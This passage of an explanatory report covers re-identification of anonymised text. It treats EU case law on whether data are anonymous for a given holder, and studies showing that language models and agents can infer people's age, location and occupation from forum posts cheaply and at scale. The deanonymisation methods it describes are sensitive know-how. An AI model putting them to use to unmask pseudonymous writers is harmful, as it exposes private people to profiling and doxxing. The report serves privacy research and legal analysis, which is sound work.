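# Re-identification of anonymised text by language models, and legal tests that depend on who holds the data

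## What it means for data to be anonymous to one holder and not another

Re-identification means working out which person a record or text belongs to after someone has removed its names and other identifiers. Organisations remove identifiers so that they can share or publish data without exposing the people in them, and because most privacy laws do not apply to anonymous data. Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed an ordinary holder's ability to re-identify people.

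The definitions used here come from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). In outline, the case concerned a public body that asked the former shareholders of a failed bank for their views. Each shareholder proved their identity and then filled in an online form, and software attached a random code to every answer. The public body sent the coded answers, without names, to a consultant who would assess the arguments in them. It kept the key that connected codes to names, and the consultant never saw it.

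Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone can pick them out directly, by a name or number, or indirectly, by facts about their body, finances or social position. The public body is the controller because it decides why and how to process the answers. The consultant is a recipient, a person or body to whom the controller passes data. The key is additional information, meaning anything outside the data that helps to identify the people in them. A public profile or a newspaper article can serve the same purpose.

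The answers are pseudonymised data because codes have replaced the identifiers and the public body stores the key separately under safeguards. Anonymous data do not relate to an identifiable person, so EU data protection law does not cover them. To decide whether data are anonymous, a court or regulator considers the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. It takes into account the cost and time required and the technology available at the time of processing.

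The answers are personal data when the public body holds them, because it has the key. They may be anonymous when the consultant holds them, if the consultant has no realistic way of finding out who wrote them. Recipient-relative anonymity means that the same data are anonymous for one holder and personal for another. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review* on the judgment, calls this the "relative" approach to personal data.

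Not having the key prevents the consultant from identifying the shareholders only to the extent that their answers don't identify them. If a shareholder mentions running the pharmacy in a small village, the consultant can identify them almost as easily as from a name.

### How ordinary facts single a person out

Names, home addresses and telephone numbers are direct identifiers. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calls them "explicit identifiers" and defines them as data that let someone contact the person with no further information. Other facts identify nobody on their own, but in combination they identify one person or very few. Sweeney calls such a combination a quasi-identifier.

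Suppose an interview transcript without names shows that the speaker lives in a city of one million people. The residents are the candidate pool, the set of people an attacker searches for a match. Each further detail about the speaker shrinks the pool. The figures below are illustrative.

| What the transcript reveals | Share of the remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | all | 1,000,000 |
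| Works as a nurse | 1 in 125 | 8,000 |
| Is aged 40 to 44 | 1 in 10 | 800 |
| Works at one particular hospital | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| Used to be a ship's engineer | 1 in 40 | 1 |

Computer scientists measure the same process in bits. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, because doubling 1 twenty times gives roughly a million. A fact that fits a share *p* of the pool supplies −log₂ *p* bits. Occupation, age band and employer supply about 7, 3.3 and 4.3 bits, which narrows the pool to about 40 people. The last fact supplies the remaining bits, a little over 5, needed to pick out one of them.

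The shares have to be shares of the people still in the pool, and these are hard to guess from the population at large. Being a woman and being black are both common, but in Sweeney's example of the town of Hampshire, Illinois, the 1990 census recorded only two black women. Someone who removes identifiers by deleting whatever looks rare will miss such combinations.

### The classic studies

Using 1990 census counts, Sweeney estimated that 87 per cent of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique by five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), date of birth and sex. The share was 53 per cent with town in place of ZIP code, and 18 per cent with county. The first figure is so high because there are far more possible combinations than people. For example, the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 5 ZIP codes, 2 sexes and birth dates spread over about 100 years,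 which allows 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters.

Sweeney's 87 per cent figure is still the one most people quote, but it is probably too high. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), Golle used the 2000 census and put the share at 63 per cent, still a clear majority of the population. He also could not reproduce Sweeney's figure from the 1990 data.

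To name the person behind a unique record, an attacker needs linkage, which means establishing that the record belongs to the same person as another record with a name attached. A Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, with names removed but ZIP code, birth date and sex left in. The governor, William Weld, assured the public that the records were safe. Sweeney linked Weld's hospital records to the Cambridge voter list, which she had bought for twenty dollars, and sent the records to his office. As the law professor Ohm recounts in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in Weld's ZIP code.

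In August 2006 the internet company AOL published twenty million search queries by 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. The number made people easier to identify because it linked all of one person's searches. Two *New York Times* reporters read the searches of user 4417749, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed they were hers.

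In the third case, re-identification required no place names or surnames. Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a research competition. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their method, which later served as a baseline for attacks by language models, scores every record by how well it fits the attacker's knowledge. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a popular one, and a rating or date that is slightly off still adds to the score. The method accepts the best record only if its score is well above the second best, and otherwise returns no match.

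Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99 per cent of records in the Netflix data. For 68 per cent, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov then took the public ratings of about fifty Internet Movie Database users and found two of them in the Netflix data with near certainty. Anyone could now read the rest of those two people's rating histories, including films that hinted at their politics and religion.

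Ohm concluded from these cases that anonymisation weakens with time. The published data stays the same after release, while computers get faster and more outside information becomes available to attackers. An attacker who has linked two datasets can also use the combined data as additional information to re-identify people in a third, and nobody can undo the link. A dataset that is anonymous today may therefore not be anonymous in ten years.

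Critics objected that the three publishers had de-identified their data badly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* similarly called Sweeney's work important but did not treat it as an indictment of de-identification in general. The objection has some merit, since a table that gives birth years and three-digit ZIP codes is much harder to attack than one with full dates. But Ohm had two good replies: first, AOL and Netflix were sophisticated companies that had thought about privacy before publishing, so less expert organisations were unlikely to do better; second, better methods cannot protect data that has already been released.

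### Why free text stayed safer

Another objection was that few people have the skill to re-identify anyone. Ohm answered that most people who had taken a database course could do it with Microsoft Excel or Access. His answer was fair for tables, where a program can match birth dates in one column with those in another, but much weaker for prose. A forum post about a night shift, a late ferry and a daughter's exam results reveals an occupation, a region and a family, but it has no columns to match. Someone had to read it, notice the clues and think of where to look them up. In the AOL case, two reporters did this for one user out of 650,000.

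People who wrote under pseudonyms still had a protection that the classic studies did not remove. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls it practical obscurity, meaning that identifying the writer is possible in principle but too expensive to do widely. Identification required either structured data or long work by skilled investigators, who kept their time for valuable targets. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) also notes that the older attacks relied on engineering specific to each kind of data and on extensive manual work.

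This protection is larger than it may seem. If an investigator needs three hours per person (an illustrative figure), ten thousand survey answers would take 30,000 hours, or more than fifteen years of full-time work. No consultant with an ordinary contract would attempt it. Automated search has lowered the cost. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile they searched, so ten thousand attempts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, without anyone having to read the answers. They point out that the models need not outdo a skilled human investigator, since they use the same clues.

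A language model is a program trained on a very large quantity of text to predict how a text continues. With further training to follow instructions, it can summarise a document, compare two documents, or deduce things the writer never stated, such as an age or a home town. Researchers call this last ability attribute inference. A language model becomes an agent when it can use tools, such as web search, over several steps to complete a task. In the agents that Wen and Li tested, the model writes a search query, other software runs it and returns the results, and the model uses them to write another query or give an answer. To use an agent, a person needs a subscription and the ability to describe a task in plain language.

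This applies directly to the consultant with the coded answers. Recipient-relative anonymity depends on recipients differing in what they can do, and on many of them being realistically unable to identify anyone. It is unclear how a legal test based on a recipient's capacity to identify people should work when almost every recipient can buy that capacity.

### Precision, recall and abstention

Whether data is anonymous to a particular holder depends partly on how often re-identification attacks work and how often they name the wrong person. Suppose an attacker has ten interview transcripts without names, and all ten speakers have public profiles. The attack names someone for six transcripts and abstains (offers no name) on the other four. Five of the six names are right.

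Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, here five out of six, or 83 per cent. Recall is the number of correct identifications divided by the number of people who could be identified, here five out of ten, or 50 per cent. An attacker can raise one by accepting a lower figure for the other. An attacker who accepts only the three matches with the strongest evidence might get three correct names, for a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 30 per cent. One who names a speaker for every transcript might get six right and four wrong, for 60 per cent on both measures. If there is also an eleventh speaker with no public profile, recall cannot change, but any name given for that transcript is wrong and lowers precision.

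A 2013 test on real people shows that measured recall can nearly double depending on the denominator. Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who share their DNA and health information for research. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the team put names to 241. The project confirmed 97 per cent of the names, counting nicknames and variants as correct; the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. At the upper figure, about 234 names were right, a recall of roughly 40 per cent among the volunteers who had given all three facts and 21 per cent among all 1,130.

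## How EU law decides whether a recipient can identify someone

EU judges and regulators ask whether the chance that a particular holder of data will identify someone is more than insignificant. The law sets no level of precision or recall at which data become personal. The test comes from two passages of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 4(1) defines personal data, and Recital 26, a paragraph of the preamble, explains how to tell whether a person is identifiable. A separate regulation with nearly the same wording applies to EU institutions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the two laws alike, so a ruling on one helps in interpreting the other.

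### The test, step by step

The test starts with whether the information relates to a person. It does if its content, purpose or effect links it to someone. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, contains examples of each. A medical record relates to the patient because of its content. The value of a house relates to the owner through its purpose when a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's bill. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes can relate to the drivers through its effect, since it also shows the firm when they take breaks.

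The next step is to decide whether the person is identified or identifiable. The EDPB takes identifying someone to mean distinguishing them from other people in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. An advertising company that recognises a visitor from site to site by their browser and screen settings has identified that visitor, because it can choose which adverts to show them. The CJEU has inferred from the word "indirectly" in Article 4(1) that information can be personal data even if it identifies nobody on its own.

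Recital 26 refers to identification by the controller "or another person" but doesn't specify which other person. German legal scholars called one reading the objective criterion: if anyone in the world could identify the person, the data is personal, so a coded record is personal data everywhere for as long as somebody keeps the key. Under the relative criterion, only the holder's ability to identify the person matters, so the same record can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The CJEU has spent almost a decade working out a position between the two.

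The last step is to consider the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. Recital 26 adds technological developments to the cost, time and available technology already mentioned.

### When somebody else holds the missing information

The dispute over the two criteria reached the CJEU in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor. Breyer had visited websites run by German federal institutions. Most of these sites logged the page visited, the time, any search terms and the IP address, a number that identifies a computer on the network. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each new connection, and only his internet provider could link it to him. He sued to stop the government from storing it after his visits. A German appeal court held that the IP address was personal data for the government only if he had revealed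 his identity during the visit, for example by entering an email address that contained his name.

The CJEU did not fully adopt either criterion. It held that the identifying information need not all be in one person's hands, which favours the objective reading. But it then asked whether the website operator itself could realistically obtain the provider's records, which is a question about one holder. German law did not allow the provider to give the records directly to the operator, but after a cyber attack the operator could apparently ask the competent authority to obtain them from the provider. The CJEU held that such a legal route made the address personal data for the operator, and left the German court to check that the route existed. It did not ask how often the government used this route, or whether anyone had considered using it to identify Breyer.

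Seven years later, the case of the lorry maker Scania involved the opposite situation, in which a holder passes data to somebody better able to identify people. EU law obliges vehicle manufacturers to give independent repairers and parts dealers the information they need for their work. Scania did not supply vehicle identification numbers, apparently in part because of data protection, according to datenrecht.ch's *ECJ in the case of Scania (Case C‑319/22)*, and a German association of parts dealers sued. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, the Court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes so for someone who reasonably has the means to associate it with a specific person. Matheson adds that the Court avoided saying outright that only the holder's perspective counts. Scania had to supply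 the numbers in any case, because the obligation is compatible with the GDPR even where a number identifies a vehicle's owner, as the CJEU's *Car manufacturers must make vehicle identification numbers available to independent operators* (2023) explains.

In the CJEU's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the holder was an advertising industry association that sets rules for how its members handle users' consent. Under these rules, software encodes a user's privacy choices as a string of characters. The association could not combine a string with the user's IP address and had no direct access to its members' data. DLA Piper's *CJEU ruling clarifies data protection and e-privacy issues* (2024) reports that the Court still considered the association to have reasonable means of identifying users because it could ask its members for the information, though the Brussels Court of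 Appeal had yet to verify this point.

So a holder that cannot identify anyone by itself may still have personal data if it can get help from others or if it gives the data to someone who can identify the people in it.

### A press release that named nobody

The case closest to the re-identification of text is *OC v Commission*, the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024). In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office published a press release about a fraud it said it had uncovered in a research project. The press release did not name the lead scientist or the university, but it revealed that she was a young Greek woman, that her father worked at the same Greek university, that the grant was about €1.1 million from a particular EU funding agency, and that the project supposedly involved more than 40 researchers. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her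 on Twitter.

She sued for damages and at first lost. The General Court, the EU's lower court, reasoned that the press release alone did not identify her. It did not consider the journalist an average reader, because he specialised in investigating science, already knew of her, and had used information from outside the release.

On appeal the CJEU rejected this reasoning. Indirect identification always involves outside information, so the journalist's use of it did not count against the researcher's claim. Investigating authorities write press releases partly for journalists, so the lower court should not have treated journalists differently from the average reader. The CJEU also found that people in the same scientific field could recognise her from the combination of details without disproportionate effort. Strangers could go to the funding agency's website, which described about 70 funded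 projects hosted in Greece, with key facts such as the project manager's name, the host institution or the amount of funding. Browsing those descriptions and running some further searches would not take disproportionate effort either, especially as an allegation of fraud gives readers a reason to look.

The website narrowed the candidates to about 70 projects. Picking one out of 70 takes just over 6 bits of information, and the press release gave the approximate size of the grant, the kind of host and the sex of the lead researcher.

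Under the judgment, the law requires only that the scientist be identifiable, so she did not have to show that any reader had identified her. The journalist's success in identifying her was not enough to decide the case, because the court still had to examine the means available to readers. The case then returned to the General Court, which ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000 on 1 October 2025, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's summary, *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*.

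### The comments sent to Deloitte

In the previous section's example, the public body is the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, and the consultant is Deloitte. In June 2017 the SRB took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, wrote down or converted its capital and sold it to Banco Santander. Deloitte assessed whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency, and the SRB invited those affected to comment.

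They wrote their comments in prose, on a form with seven questions and limited space for each answer. In total, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, most of which duplicated another comment. In June 2019 the SRB put the 1,104 comments that concerned Deloitte's valuation on a secure server, sorted by theme and without duplicates, and gave access to a small number of Deloitte staff. The SRB could later use the 33-digit codes to prove that it had considered every comment. The SRB staff who read the comments did not have the key either.

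The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates EU institutions and is separate from the EDPB, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The Supervisor found that the SRB had shared personal data and should have told people so. In 2023 the General Court annulled that decision because the Supervisor had failed to examine whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Supervisor appealed with the EDPB's support, and the European Commission supported the SRB.

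The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the appeal on 4 September 2025 and ruled on three points. The first was that opinions relate to the people who express them. The General Court had wanted the Supervisor to analyse the content, purpose and effect of the comments before linking them to anyone. The Court of Justice thought this unnecessary because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and so is "necessarily closely linked to that person". It relied on an earlier case about a professional exam, in which an examiner's remarks on a script related to the examiner as well as the candidate. This largely settles the first step of the test for anyone who holds interviews, survey answers or forum posts. If the text contains its writer's views, the only remaining question is whether the writer is identifiable.

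The Court rejected the regulators' position on identifiability. The Supervisor had argued that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone just because information exists that could link the data to a person. The EDPB warned that a controller could otherwise take data outside the law by passing them to someone without the key, who could then share, publish or send them abroad without restriction. The Court answered that pseudonymisation is a security measure and not part of the definition of personal data. If pseudonymised data were always personal for everyone, the factors in the recital (cost, time and technology) would have no practical effect. The Court also pointed out that duties such as informing people about the use of their data make no sense for an organisation that cannot identify them.

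In paragraphs 82 to 86 of the judgment, the Court brings the earlier cases together, starting with the rule that a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is in reality insignificant. It infers that a key in someone else's possession does not by itself make data personal for every holder. It then recalls *Breyer* and *IAB Europe*, where the holder could obtain the missing information from others, and Scania's case, where the recipients might be able to identify people. It uses Scania's case to answer the EDPB's warning. Data that are anonymous for one recipient become personal again when passed on if "it cannot be ruled out" that the next holder can reasonably attribute them to someone, for example by checking them against other data. They are then personal for the purposes of both that transfer and whatever the next holder does with them. The Court concludes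 that pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent everyone but the controller from identifying the people concerned.

This imposed two conditions. Deloitte had to be unable to undo the SRB's safeguards while the comments were under its control. The safeguards also had to actually prevent Deloitte from attributing comments to their authors, including by "cross-checking with other factors". The second condition matters more for prose, because prose can identify its author without the key.

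The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. It found it unnecessary to consider the Supervisor's argument that nothing prevented Deloitte from identifying the writers. The leading judgment on recipient-relative anonymity concerns 1,104 pieces of free text, but it therefore contains no finding on whether the text revealed who wrote it.

The Court could leave this open because of its ruling on the third point, the SRB's duty to inform people about recipients. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, partly so that people can decide whether to provide it. The Court therefore had to judge identifiability from the SRB's position at that time. The SRB could identify every author, so it should have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. A controller cannot leave a recipient out of its privacy notice on the ground that the recipient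 cannot identify people.

The Court of Justice set aside the 2023 judgment, definitively dismissed the SRB's claim that the information was not personal data, and sent only a complaint about good administration back to the General Court. LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that the General Court accepted the withdrawal of the case at the parties' request on 19 December 2025, without ruling on that complaint. The withdrawal mattered less than LaCasse suggests in describing the case as ending without a firm legal definition. Thomas Zerdick, the Supervisor's head of supervision and enforcement, told LaCasse that only procedural matters had remained and that the office regards the Court of Justice's ruling as "fully valid and binding".

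### Three grounds for ignoring a means

Across these cases, the Court accepts that a way of identifying someone can be disregarded if it is impossible in practice, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law. Whichever ground applies, the remaining risk of identification must be insignificant in reality.

The judgments do not treat practical impossibility and disproportionate effort as fully separate. In *Breyer* and *OC*, the Court described identification as impossible in practice because of the disproportionate effort involved, and in the SRB case it gave such effort as an example of impossibility. The EDPB lists effort as a separate ground. The difference could matter in a borderline case, such as a recipient who would need a few days of tedious work to identify someone. That recipient probably holds personal data if effort counts only when it makes identification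 practically impossible, but if effort is a separate ground, the recipient can argue that a few days is too much for what it would gain. No judgment gives a figure in hours or euros, and the only worked example is the 70 project descriptions in *OC*, which were well short of the limit.

Practical obscurity falls under the ground of effort. The legal ground does not apply merely because the law prohibits the most obvious route to identification. In *Breyer*, German law prohibited the internet provider from giving identifying information directly to the website operator, but the operator's data were still personal because it had a lawful indirect way to identify the person.

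### How the regulators now read the test

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines, meant to update a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, on 7 July 2026 and opened them to public consultation, so the wording may still change. The legal part shows how regulators intend to apply the Court's rulings, and the guidelines also contain technical criteria for testing a dataset. The EDPB now accepts that information "may be anonymous for some entities, but not for others", a position it opposed in the SRB case.

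The EDPB determines whose perspective counts by asking for whom the data should be anonymous. If a hospital sends coded patient records to an institute that decides for itself how to use them, the assessment depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf, the retailer's perspective applies to both, and the records are personal data for the agency even if it could never identify a customer. This substantially limits recipient-relative anonymity, because many consultants, cloud providers and transcription services work on a client's instructions. Deloitte's position would depend on whether it acted as an independent valuer, as the SRB described it, or on the SRB's behalf.

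The assessment need not cover an organisation that does not have the data, has no meaningful connection to anyone who does and is unlikely to receive them. Where access is possible, the people to consider may include dishonest employees, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, depending on the case. The EDPB also treats an entire dataset as containing personal data if one person in it remains identifiable. A single comment by the only pharmacist in a named village could therefore bring a set of 1,104 comments into that category.

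A recipient's means of identifying someone include those it can obtain from others. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller discovers that a certain technique would re-identify the people in its data. Its business partner could not carry out the technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique counts as one of the partner's means. The EDPB calls such a sequence of steps a chain of means, and the assessor has to estimate how likely the whole chain is to occur. A chain that requires a hacker, a leaked key and a cooperative employee is less likely than one that only requires hiring a specialist.

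Paragraph 21 of the draft applies similar reasoning to onward transfer. It covers a recipient who can't identify anyone but is reasonably likely to be able to pass the data on. If it can't be ruled out that the next holder has the means to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the next holder's use of them. They also become personal, indirectly, for the recipient that passes them on. The "can't be ruled out" standard comes from the SRB judgment. Data count as personal more easily under it than under the ordinary test, which accepts an insignificant risk of identification. In practice, a recipient who is free to share data may have to judge whether they are anonymous by what the most capable person likely to receive them could do. That restores much of the protection the regulators feared losing, without making every coded record personal for everyone who holds it.

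The assessment has to rest on objective factors, which paragraph 29 groups under five heads:

- the properties of the data, such as how unique and precise the records are
- the context, including any effective and permanent restrictions on access
- the additional information that would allow identification, and how likely the holder is to obtain it
- the cost and time of obtaining it
- the technology available at the time of processing, and developments that are reasonably foreseeable

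If the law gives the holder a way to obtain the additional information, as in *Breyer*, that way always counts.

The EDPB cautions against relying on a recipient's "lack of motivation" to find out who wrote the comments. Motives are hard to prove and can change, people sometimes identify others by accident, and outside circumstances may force an organisation to identify someone or hand over the data. The assessor should instead consider how far the value of the identified data to the holder offsets the cost of re-identification, and what risks the holder would run. In *OC*, the public's likely curiosity about a fraud counted in favour of identifiability, whereas a consultant's indifference counts for little against it. This difference is justified because a recipient can easily claim indifference and a regulator can hardly test the claim.

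The EDPB places more trust in legal bans because it starts from the assumption that people obey the law. A ban on a means of identification therefore normally removes it from the assessment. Evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break the law can rebut the assumption. Such evidence might show that the ban isn't enforced effectively, that the gains from breaking it could outweigh the costs and risks, that the relevant data are especially exposed to illegal access, or that others have breached it in comparable situations. In the EDPB's example, a media company shares data with a local authority and keeps the identifying information on its own poorly protected servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for foreign hackers who could intercept them and also break into those servers, as similar incidents have shown.

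A contract does not count as a legal ban in this sense, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The EDPB therefore allows contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures, and expects them to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. So a consultant's promise not to re-identify anyone cannot by itself make a set of comments anonymous. The technical measures also have to address the relevant risk. A secure server such as the SRB's limits who can open the comments, but does not by itself stop those people from reading a comment and searching the web for its author.

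## Inferring attributes and location from text

Finding the author of an anonymous web comment requires details to search for. Attribute inference can supply them and narrow the pool of candidates, because most writing contains clues to facts the writer never states. Dialect suggests a region, while units of measurement and references to exams, shops or trains point to a country or city. Posting times suggest a time zone, and a life event such as leaving school gives the writer's age if the reader knows the year it happened.

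### From wording to a city and an age

Suppose someone posts this invented paragraph on a running forum in March 2025:

> Did five miles on Sunday and my knee's had it, so I got the subway to work and then went the wrong way round the circle. Picked up the messages on the way home. The wee one starts P1 in August and it feels like five minutes since I was sitting my Highers, the year the Games were here.

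Measuring distance in miles rules out little, since British and American runners both do it. "Messages" for shopping and "wee" for small suggest Scotland or Ireland. P1 is the first year of primary school in both Scotland and Northern Ireland, but Scottish schools go back in August and Northern Irish ones usually in September. Highers are Scottish exams. Scotland's only underground railway is a loop in Glasgow with trains running in both directions, so the writer probably works in Glasgow and may well live there.

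Pupils usually sit Highers between 16 and 18, and Glasgow hosted the Commonwealth Games in 2014, which makes the writer about 27 to 29. Edinburgh hosted the Games in 1986, and someone who sat exams that year would now be in their mid-fifties. The subway and the small child make the 1986 date less likely, though the child could be a grandchild.

A Glaswegian would notice all this at once, but a Texan would have to look most of it up. A language model often doesn't need to, because it has trained on so much text linking Highers with Scotland and circular subways with Glasgow. Earlier programs needed a set of labelled examples for every attribute and were poor at fine distinctions. *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics* (2024) reports that a program trained on German dialects chose the right region 75 per cent of the time from three options, but only 48 per cent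 of the time from five.

### The first broad test

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested nine language models on comments from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. They sampled 520 profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums chosen because users were likely to reveal personal information there. The models had to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

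The researchers had no confirmed facts about these users, so they labelled the profiles themselves by reading the comments. They rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from, although the models could not, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The main test used the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of, about two per profile.

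GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched the label with its first guess 85.5 per cent of the time (top-1 accuracy) and with one of its first three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time (top-3 accuracy). The top-3 figure is inflated because some attributes had few possible answers. Sex, which accounted for about a quarter of the labels, had two, so three guesses were certain to include the right one. Relationship status had only four. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent with one guess to 94.3 per cent with three, and from 40 to 81 per cent on how often a person gets emotional support, largely because there were few possible answers.

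Labelling took the researchers 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, so it was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

The 85.5 per cent figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on attributes those readers could infer. It excludes roughly three quarters of the possible attributes, for which the comments gave the readers too little information, so it does not measure GPT-4's accuracy across all attributes of a random user. But the labels are fairly consistent, because a second researcher who checked a sample of 246 agreed with the first on 222.

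### Synthetic users and longer histories

Staab and colleagues could not publish their Reddit data without exposing the people in it. Several of the same researchers therefore built SynthPAI, a public benchmark of invented users (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024, *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*). They generated 300 profiles and had GPT-4 write forum comments as these users, hinting at their attributes without stating them. After checking the results by hand, they had 7,823 comments and 1,110 verified labels. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these comments from real ones were right 51.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

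GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on SynthPAI, about ten points below its score on real Reddit comments. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the gap partly to real people sometimes stating their age or city outright. But synthetic data could also make the task too easy. If GPT-4 writes a 60-year-old's comments using patterns it associates with that age, a model with the same associations has an advantage in guessing the age.

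*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One plans, one collects a user's posts, one extracts personal details, and one resolves contradictions between those details. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.59 per Twitter user, while a person took roughly an hour. The table compares first-guess accuracy in per cent.

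| Attribute | GPT-4 on real Reddit users (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-4 on SynthPAI (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | AutoProfiler with GPT-5 on SynthPAI (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 97.5 |
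| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 78.9 |

When AutoProfiler was run on real Twitter accounts with names, places and organisations masked, 82 to 91 per cent of the attributes it inferred were correct, depending on the model and the type of user. In a different task, Du and colleagues gave GPT-4 the inferred attributes of verified public figures, told it that the person was well known, and asked for a name. They report accuracies of 85 to 92 per cent, or 95 per cent with GPT-5. Naming a public figure this way is much easier than naming a private individual, because the candidates are all famous and GPT-4's training data contains a lot about them.

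A later comparison casts doubt on how much AutoProfiler's four agents add. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with the same model, GPT-4o. On SynthPAI, AutoProfiler scored 88.3 per cent and the simpler method of Staab and colleagues 88.7 per cent. The paper also tested the methods on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex beside their username, which is more reliable than a researcher's reading of their posts. Comments that stated the answer were removed. The simpler method got 92 per cent right overall but failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208. Khan and colleagues' own system, which organises a user's posts into a network of linked facts, processed all 208 and was right 81 per cent of the time on age and 88.5 per cent on sex.

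### How precisely text reveals a location

A "correct" answer about location can mean a street, a city or a country. Staab and colleagues did not accept "Ohio" for someone from Cleveland, whereas Khan and colleagues counted a correct broader area as a success, so their percentages for location are not directly comparable.

Other researchers measure the distance between the predicted and the true place. Lutsai and Lampert (2023), in *Predicting the Geolocation of Tweets Using transformer models on Customized Data*, trained an older kind of language model on tweets and the information attached to them. Its median error was under 30 km worldwide and under 15 km in the United States. Half the predictions were closer than that, but a median doesn't measure how far off the worst ones were. Another common measure is the share of predictions within 161 km (100 miles) of the true place, so placing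 the Glasgow runner in Edinburgh would count as correct. *A Practical Guide for the Effective Evaluation of Twitter User Geolocation* (2019) calls this threshold perhaps arbitrary.

Current general-purpose models are good at locating described places. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 located old plots of land from their written descriptions with a mean error of 23 km, against 71 km for a professional map analyst. Finding a writer's home is harder, because people also write about places where they work, grew up or go on holiday. *Document Geocoding for Inferring Spatial Familiarity Within Reddit Text* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2026) therefore treats the places in someone's posts as places the person knows. For London users, these places were on average 3.48 km from the boundary of the area the user was labelled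 with. That is close enough to suggest a part of the city, but it doesn't show that the person lives there.

Using more kinds of evidence makes it easier to infer where someone lives. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) estimates where Reddit users live from their words, the forums they join and when they post. When the evidence for a US state is weak, it records only the country. An attacker who guesses a city for every user will make more mistakes.

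### Memory, stereotype and evidence

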